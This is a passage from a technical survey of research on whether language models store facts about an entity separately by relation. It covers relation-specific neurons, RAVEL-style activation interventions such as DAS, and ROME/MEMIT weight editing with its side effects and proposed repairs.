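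Many facts also seem to depend on the whole set of neurons. Liu and colleagues found 103 questions that the smaller model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but not with 3,000 off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model failed on 25 of them.

Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport also lowered accuracy on the athlete's position, and switching off those for *father* lowered accuracy on *mother*. In the smaller model, *father* and *mother* shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons. This overlap may be partly because the two relations have many subjects in common in the data.

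Accuracy on some relations rose instead. In the smaller model, accuracy on *mother* rose when the researchers switched off the neurons for any of five other relations. In both models, switching off the neurons for chief executives slightly improved answers about company headquarters. Liu and colleagues think neurons for one relation can push the model towards wrong answers to questions about another, and that a smaller model has less capacity to keep the relations separate. Small gains could also be due to chance, because one extra correct answer out of 50 adds two percentage points.

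*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer separation between subjects and relations. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into rarely active features, to find groups of features in Gemma 2 2B for ten countries and three relations. The groups for most countries began in the first layer, while those for relations were mainly in later layers.

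Switching off the group for China made the model answer a question about China's capital with other capitals, such as Madrid. Switching off the group for *capital* made it give words such as "China" and "Shanghai" as well as "Beijing". Switching off one relation's group and strengthening another's made the model answer a different question about the same country 93% of the time. But neither kind of group is specific to a single fact, because the China group affects what the model says about China and the *capital* group affects the capitals of all ten countries.

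Switching off these groups left accuracy on other country questions at 100%, but that score excludes questions that overlapped with the target. The excluded questions probably include others about China, since switching off China's group would have changed those answers too.

Attention heads may be harder to separate by relation. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looked for heads that make a model favour a distracting word in the prompt. Switching off heads chosen for one kind of relation damaged ordinary recall more than switching off heads chosen across several kinds. The paper suggests that the narrower search also picks up heads that help recall the facts.

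### What this means for removing one fact

These accounts give different predictions for an editor who wants to remove the country of Paris and keep its language.

If the maps extract properties, erasing the country directions from Paris's vector could remove its country but keep its language, provided that language uses other directions. Removing one relation alone would be much harder for someone who was born in Poland and is a French citizen. Both facts have a country as the answer, so erasing the country directions could remove both.

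The entity lens suggests that the edit would be easiest to find for facts that a subject strongly evokes, such as a city's country, and hardest for facts such as a person's father. If "France" is a general association of Paris, weakening it could also change the answers to other questions about the city.

The geometric theory gives the most reason to think that one relation can be removed alone. Under this theory, an editor can erase Paris's country by setting one block of Paris's vector to zero, which leaves Rome's country and every other fact about Paris intact. In a crowded network, the same edit might make the model give another attribute of Paris, such as "French", when asked for its country. And if France has a separate vector that stores its cities, Paris would still be among them.

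We can't use relation-specific neurons to remove only the fact that Paris is in France. Switching off the neurons for *country* would also affect Rome, and the model might still answer correctly for Paris, because well-known facts tend to survive. These neurons would be a more suitable target for removing *country* for every city.

The accounts are partly compatible, since a model could store attributes in the subject's vector and use relation-specific neurons to select among them. In that case, someone who wants to remove one fact should change the subject's vector, or the weights that write the attribute into it, rather than the relation-specific neurons.

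## Can one attribute be changed in the activations while the others stay fixed?

Edits made with inverted linear maps often change which instrument a model gives for a musician, but the experiments didn't measure what else changed. A more direct test is to change one attribute of an entity inside the model and then ask the model about the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark around this test, and several later studies have reused or adapted it.

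### Giving Paris the continent of Tokyo

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has between 563 and 3,552 entities, and every entity has all the attributes of its type. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone, and a verb's are its definition, past tense, pronunciation and singular form.

Some prompts ask for one attribute, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Others only mention an entity, such as "Tokyo is a large city". To test whether the continent can change alone, the researchers do the following:

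1. They run the model on the sentence about Tokyo and record its activations at the last token of the city's name.
2. They run it on "Paris is in the continent of". At the last token of "Paris", they replace the part of the vector that supposedly holds the continent with the same part of Tokyo's vector. The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
3. They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

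Let A be the attribute the edit should change, e the entity in the question and e′ the entity that supplies the new value. M(B, e) is the model's answer about attribute B of e after the replacement. The scores are

Cause(A) = average of [M(A, e) = A(e′)]

Isolation(A) = average over all B ≠ A of [M(B, e) = B(e)]

Disentangle(A) = ½ (Cause(A) + Isolation(A))

As before, a bracket counts as one if it is true and zero if not.

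Only disentangle scores well above 50% are evidence that an edit changed one attribute alone. An edit that does nothing gets about 50%, because its isolation score is nearly perfect and its cause score is close to zero, at least for attributes with many possible values. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also gets about 50%, because its cause score is high and its isolation score is low.

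The isolation score is also an average over attributes. A city has five attributes besides its country, so an edit to the country that always changed the language but never the other four would still score 80%.

### Choosing which part to replace

The methods in the benchmark differ in how they find the part of the vector to replace. The simplest is a mask, which selects individual numbers. A mask fails if two attributes share the same numbers. For example, if the sum of two numbers gives the continent and their difference gives the language, replacing either number changes both attributes.

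Distributed alignment search (DAS) solves this by rotating the vector to new axes. In the example, one new axis would be the sum and the other the difference, so a researcher could replace the sum and leave the difference alone. In general, DAS learns k perpendicular directions of length one, which form the rows of a matrix W. It then replaces only what lies along those directions:

h* = h_Paris + WᵀW(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

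The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts W to make the model more likely to answer "Asia" after the replacement:

L_cause = cross-entropy between the model's answer about A and A(e′)

This loss takes no account of the city's other attributes, so DAS can learn directions that change them too. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced a multi-task form, which adds a penalty whenever the replacement disturbs another answer:

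L = L_cause + average over all B ≠ A of L_isolation(B)

Here L_isolation(B) is the cross-entropy between the answer about B and its original value. The researchers also made a multi-task version of the mask.

Three other methods in the comparison don't train on the results of interventions. The first trains an adversarial probe to find directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. The second uses principal components, and the third uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each vector of 4,096 numbers. For both of these, a classifier then chooses the components or features that best predict the attribute. Sparse autoencoders have a further disadvantage because they reconstruct the original vector imperfectly, which adds some error to the edit.

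### Results on Llama 2

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on entities and prompts that it usually answered correctly. They measured each method on new entities with familiar prompts, then on familiar entities with new prompts. These are the average disentangle scores across the five types of entity:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
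| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Multi-task DAS was clearly the best method, but on new entities it scored only about 10 points higher than making no edit. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly lower than making no edit. On cities, its edits left the other attributes intact 82% of the time but changed the intended one only 24% of the time.

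Results from the adversarial probe again show that information a classifier can read from the activations may not control the model's answer. In layer 7, linear classifiers could read the continent of new cities with 96% accuracy. But when the researchers replaced the directions the adversarial probe had found for continent, the model gave the new continent only 21% of the time.

Cities were the best case for multi-task DAS on new entities. The table compares it with ordinary DAS on cities that neither method had seen in training:

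| Attribute changed | Cause, DAS | Isolation, DAS | Cause, multi-task | Isolation, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Latitude | 63% | 53% | 48% | 91% |
| Longitude | 57% | 50% | 46% | 93% |
| Timezone | 74% | 71% | 62% | 93% |

Protecting the other attributes made every edit less effective. The drop was much larger for the language of familiar cities in new prompts. Isolation rose from 28% to 90%, but the cause score fell from 54% to 20%, so four edits in five failed to produce the intended language.

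The problem is clearest with verbs. On new verbs, ordinary DAS transferred the past tense 92% of the time but kept the other attributes only 12% of the time. Multi-task DAS transferred the past tense 1% of the time and kept the other attributes 88% of the time. This may be because a verb's past tense and singular form, such as "walked" and "walks", share most of their spelling, so it is hard to replace one while preserving the other.

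### Which attributes separate

With multi-task DAS, Huang and colleagues could change either language or continent with little effect on the other. Multi-task DAS also made timezone and continent much easier to separate. With ordinary DAS, replacing the continent directions changed the timezone 62% of the time, partly because many timezone names, such as "America/Chicago", begin with the name of a continent or something close to it.

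None of the five methods trained with labels, including the masks and the adversarial probe, cleanly separated country from language or latitude from longitude.

Correlation can explain the result for country and language, but not the one for latitude and longitude. A city's country usually determines its language, so a model could save space by using some of the same directions for both. Latitude and longitude are among the least correlated attributes in the data, but both are numbers from overlapping ranges. Their result therefore fits the finding by Christ and colleagues that linear maps often extract a type of property rather than one particular relation.

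Attributes were easier to separate in later layers. For *country*, the isolation score of multi-task DAS rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, while the cause score was already fairly high at layer 8. In earlier layers, the directions didn't work for new cities. This makes sense if the early MLP layers are still adding facts to the city's vector. The earliest layer where an edit works is therefore a poor choice for changing a single attribute.

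A perfect score on RAVEL isn't always the right goal, though. RAVEL is designed to measure whether attributes can vary independently. If an edit changes Paris's country to Japan, the test counts "Europe" as the correct continent and a change to "Asia" as a failure, although the continent should follow from the new country.

### Newer models and methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with three city attributes. Half of the test questions are about the attribute that the edit should change, and half are about one that it should preserve. Training covers both kinds, so DAS here is close to the multi-task form.

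Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, added a rival method. It also learns a set of directions to replace, but takes its training targets from the model's own answers instead of a list of correct ones. They also measured what happens with random directions. The table gives the share of correct answers at each method's best layer:

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
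|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85% | 67% | 70% | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| Muratore and Mathis | 80% | 60% | 64% | 77% | 63% | 67% |
| Mask on neurons | 71% | 65% | 58% | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 72% | 56% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Mask on principal components | 70% | 53% | 56% | 74% | 54% | 57% |
| Whole vector | 62% | 57% | 56% | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Random directions | 62% | 51% | 55% | 62% | 51% | 57% |

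DAS still leads in all six columns, two years after RAVEL. Muratore and Mathis think their method does worse here because the models' own answers were poor training targets. They scored each model's preferences over a list of countries, continents and languages, and the top choice was correct only 44% of the time for questions about continents.

The random directions show how much of each score comes from leaving answers unchanged. DAS beats them by 21 to 23 points for continent, but by only 13 to 16 points for country and language. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the three attributes can generally be separated, with weaker results for Llama. That seems right for continent, but for country in Llama, DAS still fails on more than a third of the questions, so "partly separated" describes that case better.

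Sparse autoencoders again did poorly. On average across layers, a mask on their features did worse than a mask on the model's ordinary neurons in every column. This is disappointing because sparse autoencoders are meant to give each concept its own features.

How well sparse autoencoders separate attributes depends on their design. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and included RAVEL among their tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best with 20 to 200 features active at once, the range researchers normally use. Scores also rose with more active features, and the best came with over 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse autoencoders combine several concepts into one feature. Mueller and colleagues used two existing collections of autoencoders, neither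 of them Matryoshka, so a better design might narrow the gap with DAS.

### Do the methods fail, or does the model share?

When an edit to *country* also changes the language, the method may have found the wrong directions, or the model may use the same directions for both attributes. The results so far suggest that both happen.

Some of the failures clearly came from the methods. Multi-task training raised the isolation score for continent from 67% to 92% on the same cities in the same model, so many of the side effects of ordinary DAS were avoidable.

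These methods are also limited by where they make the edit. Huang and colleagues edited only the last token of the entity's name, in one layer at a time, and they note that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers. Studies of facts given in the prompt have found copies of the same information at neighbouring tokens, so editing one token could leave a conflicting copy at another.

There is good evidence that using only one layer makes separation look harder than it is. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, adapted RAVEL to test entity types. For example, after they transferred Australia's type to Amsterdam, the model should call Amsterdam a country but still place it in the Netherlands.

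Multi-task DAS was the best single-layer method on Qwen3-8B, with a disentangle score of 59%, compared with 50% for an edit that does nothing. The researchers also spread the edit over adjacent layers, with a separate set of directions in each. With 1,024 directions in total, ordinary DAS scored 58.4% in one layer, 64.3% across two and 66.0% across four. The gain from four layers came entirely from isolation, which rose from 58% to 77%, while the cause score fell slightly. They edited only one token, so editing several might help further.

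The results also varied by entity type, with airports, currencies and universities relatively easy to edit and bodies of water, foods and materials harder. Zhang et al. leave open whether the remaining failures come from imprecise methods or from real entanglement in the model.

The best evidence that country and language share storage is that five methods with different training objectives failed to separate them. But all five selected either individual numbers or linear directions, at the same token, so they could all have missed the same separation. A third possibility is that the model stores the two attributes separately but uses the country to work out the language in a later layer. Changing the country would then change the language, however precise the edit was. RAVEL can't distinguish this from shared storage.

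A high isolation score can also overstate how well the attributes separate. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained multi-task DAS to isolate *language* in Llama-3.1-8B. On new examples, the edited model gave the expected answer only 14.3% of the time. When they then tested pairs of cities, only about 10% of the pairs could exchange languages successfully in both directions.

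The successful pairs fell mostly into two groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, where about 98% of exchanges worked. These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because exchanging the languages of two cities that speak the same one should leave both answers unchanged, so an edit that does nothing would also pass. Exchanges between cities with different languages mostly failed. Li and her co-authors conclude that the method achieved its partial isolation by losing most of the information about language.

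This fits the original results for familiar cities in new prompts, where multi-task training protected the other attributes but usually left the language unchanged. Mueller and colleagues got better results for language on a version of the same model, though they scored it differently. The evidence of a clean edit is therefore weakest for language, even though language can be separated from continent.

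### Could the training create the effect?

DAS learns directions that produce a particular answer, so it might force that answer without finding where the model stores the attribute. Muratore and Mathis warn that a set of directions can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the attribute it is supposed to represent.

A vector with two numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the first number is 1 for French-speaking cities and −1 for Japanese-speaking ones, but no later layer uses it. The second number can push the model towards the answer "French" or "Japanese", but it is always zero in ordinary text. Paris is then (1, 0) and Tokyo is (−1, 0). The model must get its answer about language from somewhere else.

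DAS could learn the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. Replacing what lies along it turns Paris into

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, so the model answers "Japanese". The edit succeeds even though the model normally uses neither number to recall a city's language. Testing on new cities wouldn't reveal this problem, because the edit works for any city whose first number records its language. Replacing each number separately would reveal it, because neither replacement changes the answer. The model ignores the first number, and the second is zero for both cities.

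Muratore and Mathis's comparison with random directions rules out the possibility that almost any replacement would work as well. But random directions aren't trained, so a trained editor could still be succeeding by exploiting an unused pathway. A strong RAVEL score therefore shows that an editor can change one answer and keep the others, but it is weaker evidence that the model stores the attribute in the directions the editor changes.

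The isolation loss doesn't solve this either. In the example, the diagonal edit might leave the answer to every question about the continent unchanged, and its isolation score would then be perfect.

### Replacing a value is not deleting it

All of these tests give an entity another entity's value. For example, Paris gets Tokyo's continent, and the test succeeds if the model answers "Asia". Deleting the fact would mean that the model gives no continent for Paris, and no other city could supply that missing value. Setting the continent directions to zero might not delete the fact either, because zero could represent an average of all continents or lie closest to one of them.

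A successful replacement also doesn't show that the old value is gone. DAS leaves everything outside its chosen directions unchanged, so traces of "Europe" could remain there, too weak to override "Asia". If an editor then removed "Asia", the model might use "Europe" again.

Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few important sparse autoencoder features can be enough to alter an answer, even when many other features also represent the same concept. Setting features to zero is a stricter test, because the concept disappears only if the researcher has found all the features that matter.

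They included two tests of this kind. In one, they trained a probe for each of several classes, set the features most relevant to one class to zero, and checked whether only that class's probe lost accuracy. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on this test too. But the test only measures what probes can detect in the autoencoder's output. It doesn't involve questioning the model, so it can't show whether a model would stop saying that Paris is in Europe.

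## Can one fact be rewritten in the weights without changing the subject's other facts?

Editing the activations to give Paris another city's continent affects only one run of the model, so changing the answer in every conversation requires editing the weights. The best-known methods for this, ROME and MEMIT, nearly always change the chosen fact and mostly leave facts about other subjects unchanged, but they often damage the same subject's other relations. This is largely because of how they compute the edit.

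### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Let k be the longer vector inside an MLP layer and W the layer's second matrix, so that the output is v = Wk. We can treat W as a memory that stores the value v under the key k.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They found that MLP layers in the middle of the model matter most when it processes the last token of the subject's name, so ROME makes its edit there. To move Paris to Italy, it does the following:

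1. It puts random text in front of the prompt several times and averages the keys at the last token of "Paris". The result is k\*.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Italy" when v\* replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Paris is a" close to the original.
3. It changes W so that k\* retrieves v\*, with as little effect as possible on what other keys retrieve.

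The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K₀ be keys from ordinary text, and let C = K₀K₀ᵀ. If r = v\* − Wk\* is the required change in the value, the change in the weights, Δ, must satisfy Δk\* = r. ROME picks the Δ that also makes ‖ΔK₀‖² as small as possible. At the minimum, ΔC equals λk\*ᵀ for some vector λ, and the condition on k\* determines λ:

Δ = r k\*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The effect on any other key k is then

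Δk = r (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Every key therefore gets the same change r, scaled by the key's similarity to k\*. This similarity is one for k\* itself and zero for a key perpendicular to k\* after C⁻¹ rescales the space.

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. If K holds the keys of all the edited facts and R holds the changes in their values, the update for one layer is

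Δ = R Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) show in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that ROME and MEMIT both balance storing new values against preserving old ones. ROME requires the new value to be stored exactly, while MEMIT uses a least-squares compromise.

### Two relations, one key

A transformer processes text from left to right, so the key at "Paris" depends only on the text up to that word. The key is therefore identical in "Paris is in the country of" and "Paris has the official language". If the relation comes first, as in "The country of Paris is", the key can differ, but apparently not by much. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found that the keys for two facts about one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1.

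Keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine of about 0.04 between keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 between keys for different wordings of the same fact.

This explains why an edit to Paris mostly leaves facts about Rome unchanged. It also means that a question about the language of Paris retrieves the whole new value, because the layer has no separate value for language. ROME can preserve the language only if v\* still encodes it.

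### A worked edit

Suppose the layer's value for Paris is v = (1, 1). Later layers read the country from the dot product of v with a₁ = (1, 0), and the language from the dot product of v with a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A positive country reading gives France, and a positive language reading gives French. The country reading is now 1 and the language reading is 1.4. The edit has to change the country reading to −1.

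| Change to the value | New value | Country reading | Language reading | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| (−2, 1.5) | (−1, 2.5) | −1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The shortest change that works is (−2, 0). Gradient descent would also find it if the loss depended only on the country, because every step would move the value along a₁. After this change, the model would still answer "French", but with a reading of only 0.2. A test that recorded only the top answer would show no damage, although a small disturbance could now change that answer.

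The change (−2, 1.5) flips the country and leaves the language reading exactly as it was, but it is 25% longer. If the two reading vectors have length one and a dot product of ρ, the shortest change that does this has length

2/√(1 − ρ²)

This is 2.5 when ρ is 0.6, 4.6 when it is 0.9 and 14.2 when it is 0.99. If the two vectors coincide, no change works. A longer change also affects other subjects more, because the effect on every other key is proportional to r.

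Each relation an editor wants to protect adds a condition on the edit. In two dimensions, protecting a third relation would generally make any edit impossible. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so it may be possible to protect many relations at once, but the editor still has to specify which ones. ROME's loss protects only the continuation of "Paris is a", which may contain little information about the city's language.

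### How much damage do real edits do?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured this damage on 1,683 facts, editing one at a time. In their example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York. They then checked whether the model considered the right colour of the tower more likely than "New York". They also checked whether it still placed other landmarks, such as the Louvre, in the right city. The table gives the share of cases in which the right answer was more likely than the edited one:

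| Model | Editor | Same subject, unrelated relation | Other subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 80% | 82% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 26% | 81% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 93% | 87% |
| Llama3-8B | ROME | 29% | 82% |
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 17% | 83% |

The edits hardly affected other subjects, but in most cases they made the model more likely to give "New York" than the correct colour as the tower's colour. We'd expect this pattern if a subject's relations share a key.

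The worked example can't fully explain this, because it assumes that later layers keep using the value in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that the edit also changes attention. Some heads at the last token of the prompt attend far more to the subject's name than before, and the new answer outweighs the rest of the question. In GPT-J, the size of this shift correlated at 0.62 with the probability of the wrong answer.

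To test whether the shift causes the errors, they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers. This cut the probability of the edited answer by 54% in one kind of test and by 90% in another. They also added a penalty to ROME's loss for heads that attend too strongly to the subject. The penalty raised the score for unrelated relations from 12% to 28% in GPT-J and from 29% to 48% in Llama3-8B, but lowered success on rewordings of the edited fact by about three percentage points. Most of the damage remained, so excessive attention is probably only part of the problem.

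Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, also found that attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to the new answer, even though ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights.

### Damage beyond the subject

An edit can harm the model much more widely. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in an artificial world where they knew every fact. They arranged its 2,048 entities in three independent random rings, each with eight relations such as "two steps clockwise". They trained a two-layer transformer on walks around the rings, and it recalled 94% to 99% of the facts. Its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings.

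They then used ROME to move one entity's neighbour to a wrong position. Accuracy on facts from an unrelated ring fell by about two percentage points when the new position was one step from the old one, by 67 points when it was two steps away, and by about 75 when it was three or four. The edits also distorted the rings, which Nishi and colleagues call "representation shattering". Their measure of this distortion rose from 1.8 for one-step moves to about 28 for four-step moves.

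Some loss in the edited ring is unavoidable, because moving one neighbour contradicts other facts in that ring. But the unrelated rings should not have changed. Even correcting a fact the model had learned wrongly lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. This seems far worse than the damage to other subjects in GPT-J. The model's size may be part of the reason, since a tiny network with thousands of entities probably has less room to keep their keys apart.

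The researchers saw a milder version of this in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where they used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months. As the errors grew from one month to three, the ring that the months form in the model's vectors became more distorted, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. If this holds more widely, and the model represents France as closer to Italy than to Japan, replacing France with Italy may do less harm than replacing it with Japan.

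Damage can also build up over many edits. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), MEMIT failed within 2,000 edits when the researchers applied them in sequence, but kept working after 10,000 when they computed all the edits together. They derived a sequential update that gives the same weights as the joint one, so this kind of damage seems avoidable. However, the new update wouldn't separate two relations that share a key.

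### Facts that should change too

A good edit must also update whatever follows from the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to test both requirements. For each of 54 relations, they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. If an edit changes someone's mother, for example, the siblings, aunts and uncles may have to change, but the date of birth should not.

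The benchmark's relation specificity score covers the facts that should stay. Its logical generalization score covers the facts that follow from the edit by simple rules, such as that siblings are siblings of each other. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only test questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Editor | Relation specificity | Logical generalization |
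|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| MEMIT | 39.1% | 29.0% |

The edits therefore changed some facts they should have left alone and missed others they should have changed. The problem also occurs in LLaMA2-7B, a newer model than GPT-2 XL. On 120 RippleEdits cases about well-known entities, Cao and colleagues measured a relation specificity of 53% for ROME and 41% for MEMIT in that model.

An edit's consequences were hardest to update when the subject was well known. When ROME edited GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% on randomly chosen facts and 5.5% on facts about popular entities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular entities have more consequences to update.

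Cohen and colleagues got better results by stating the new fact in the prompt. They put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question, and in LLaMA this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average across all their criteria. The prompt doesn't change the stored value, so the model can combine the new fact with the other facts it stores about the subject, but the old fact also stays in the weights.

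An edit often has no effect when the prompt asks about the fact in reverse. In the LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome*, a model that ROME had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum". The prompt doesn't contain the tower's name, so no token produces the edited key. Meng, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits a fact in only one direction and that changing both takes two edits.

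An edit can also have little effect when the prompt asks for the relation. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) used ROME to give Lyon a new twin city. When they asked GPT-2 XL for the twin city, the new answer was on average 98 percentage points more likely than the old one. When they gave the model both cities and asked how they were related, the difference was only 0.17 points. Editing the answer to the relation question likewise had little effect on the twin-city answer. One triple can evidently depend on several pieces of stored information, and ROME rewrites only the one its prompt uses.

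### Several edits to one subject

Suppose an engineer wants to change both the country and the language of Paris. With ROME, the second edit assigns a new value to almost the same key, so it can overwrite the first. If MEMIT makes both edits at once, the least-squares solution for two identical keys lies near the average of the two values, so the model may give neither of the new answers.

Duan and colleagues built a benchmark of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. The standard benchmark, CounterFact, averages only 1.1 facts per subject, which helps explain why earlier tests missed the problem. ROME and MEMIT did substantially worse when all the edits were about one subject than when each was about a different one. The first edit also survived less well if the last edit was about the same subject.

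A later method, MEMIT-Merge, avoids the clash by searching for a single value that gives all the new answers. Liu, Si and colleagues found this value fragile when they measured how much random noise they could add to it before the model lost the edited facts. The limit averaged 92.9 for isolated edits but only 23.3 for joint edits to several relations of one subject. Rephrasing a statement as a question or an instruction shifted the layer's output by about 26.1, more than the joint-edit limit. The edited model could therefore complete the original sentence but often failed when asked a question.

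To explain the drop, they compared the directions in which training would push the value (the gradients) for different relations of one subject. These gradients were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.04 to 0.08. In their explanation, each relation restricts the value to some region, and only a small region satisfies all the relations.

The same measurement is encouraging for changing one relation alone. In the worked example, perpendicular reading vectors are the best case, because flipping the country then requires nothing extra and leaves the language unchanged. This seems to conflict with the heavy damage that Wang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that gradients describe only small changes, while an actual edit moves the value a long way and also shifts attention. The noise test measures how well the edited facts survive, not what happened to the unedited relations.

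### Three proposed repairs

Liu, Si and colleagues propose RoSE, which makes two changes to MEMIT-Merge. It averages the gradients over several wordings of each relation before combining the relations, which makes the value less fragile. It also replaces C with the identity matrix in the update formula. C is meant to protect other subjects, but their keys are already nearly perpendicular, and C⁻¹ greatly magnifies small differences between wordings.

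RoSE raised the success rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 75.5% to 86.7% on questions phrased as instructions, and from 52.8% to 63.8% on paraphrases. The score for unrelated facts fell by only half a point. RoSE therefore makes several edits to one subject more reliable, but the main results don't include a separate score for that subject's unedited relations. RoSE also needs all the edits to a subject at the same time.

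Joint neighbourhood optimisation deals more directly with the unedited relations. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, first tested five existing editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed but corrupted 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

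For each edit, the method lists the facts to update and the facts to preserve. It then chooses the new values together, penalising large changes, especially where an edited key is close to a preserved one. If the chosen values don't produce the intended answers, it doesn't make the edit.

In Llama3-8B, relation specificity rose to 72.4%, compared with 58.7% for the best competing method and 36.1% for ROME. Logical generalization was 72.1%, compared with 63.1% for the best competing method. But the share of requested edits that worked fell from 99.2% to 96.2%, mostly because of refusals. Without the penalty on long changes, relation specificity was only 56.1%.

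A bound in the same paper shows how far this approach can go. If d is the cosine between an edited key and a preserved key, and the preserved value must stay exactly the same, the length of the change is at most

‖r‖ ≤ B‖k‖√(1 − d²)

where k is the edited key and B limits the size of the weight update. When two relations share a key, d is one and no change is possible. The method gets round this by allowing the preserved value to change a little. It doesn't put the preserved answers themselves into its loss, so it limits the damage mainly by keeping changes short, not by steering them around what the other relations read.

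The third repair gives each relation its own key. *ALOE*, by Li, Xu and Xu (2026), leaves W in place and adds a separate correction for each edit:

output = Wh + U g(h)

Here h is the input to W, U holds the corrections, and g(h) determines which of them are active. Li, Xu and Xu train g on complete requests, including the relation, and use prompts about the same subject but other relations as counterexamples. A correction to the birthplace can therefore stay inactive when someone asks about the employer.

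In a test with several relations of the same subject, the trained addresses matched the right request 86% of the time, versus 31% for the model's ordinary activations. Across three models and three benchmarks, 95.5% to 99.9% of edits worked, and 98.1% to 100% of out-of-scope answers stayed the same.

However, the edits carried over to only 22% to 47% of rewordings. On a scale from zero to one, the corrections' activation averaged 0.86 for the original wording and 0.06 for rephrased questions. Some of ALOE's precision may therefore come from edits that rarely take effect. The original weights also remain in place, which matters if the aim is to remove the old fact and not just override it.

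### Damage or consequence?

An edit's damage score depends on which facts the tester expects to stay the same. Suppose an edit changes Rome's country from Italy to France, and the model then outputs French as the language spoken in Rome. Cohen and colleagues give the city's language as an example of a fact that should change. RAVEL, the benchmark for edits to activations, would count the same answer as a failure.

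It is sometimes unclear which other facts should change after an edit. Nishi and colleagues imagine an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 most valuable player award to Reggie Miller. They ask whether the model should then conclude that Jordan's team never reached that year's finals, or that Miller played for it. The edited triple doesn't determine the answer, since a world in which Miller won could differ from ours in many ways.

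A list of dependent relations, like the one in RippleEdits, at least makes the tester's choice explicit. But the list applies to a whole relation, while the right choice can depend on the particular edit. For example, Paris's continent depends on which country replaces France.

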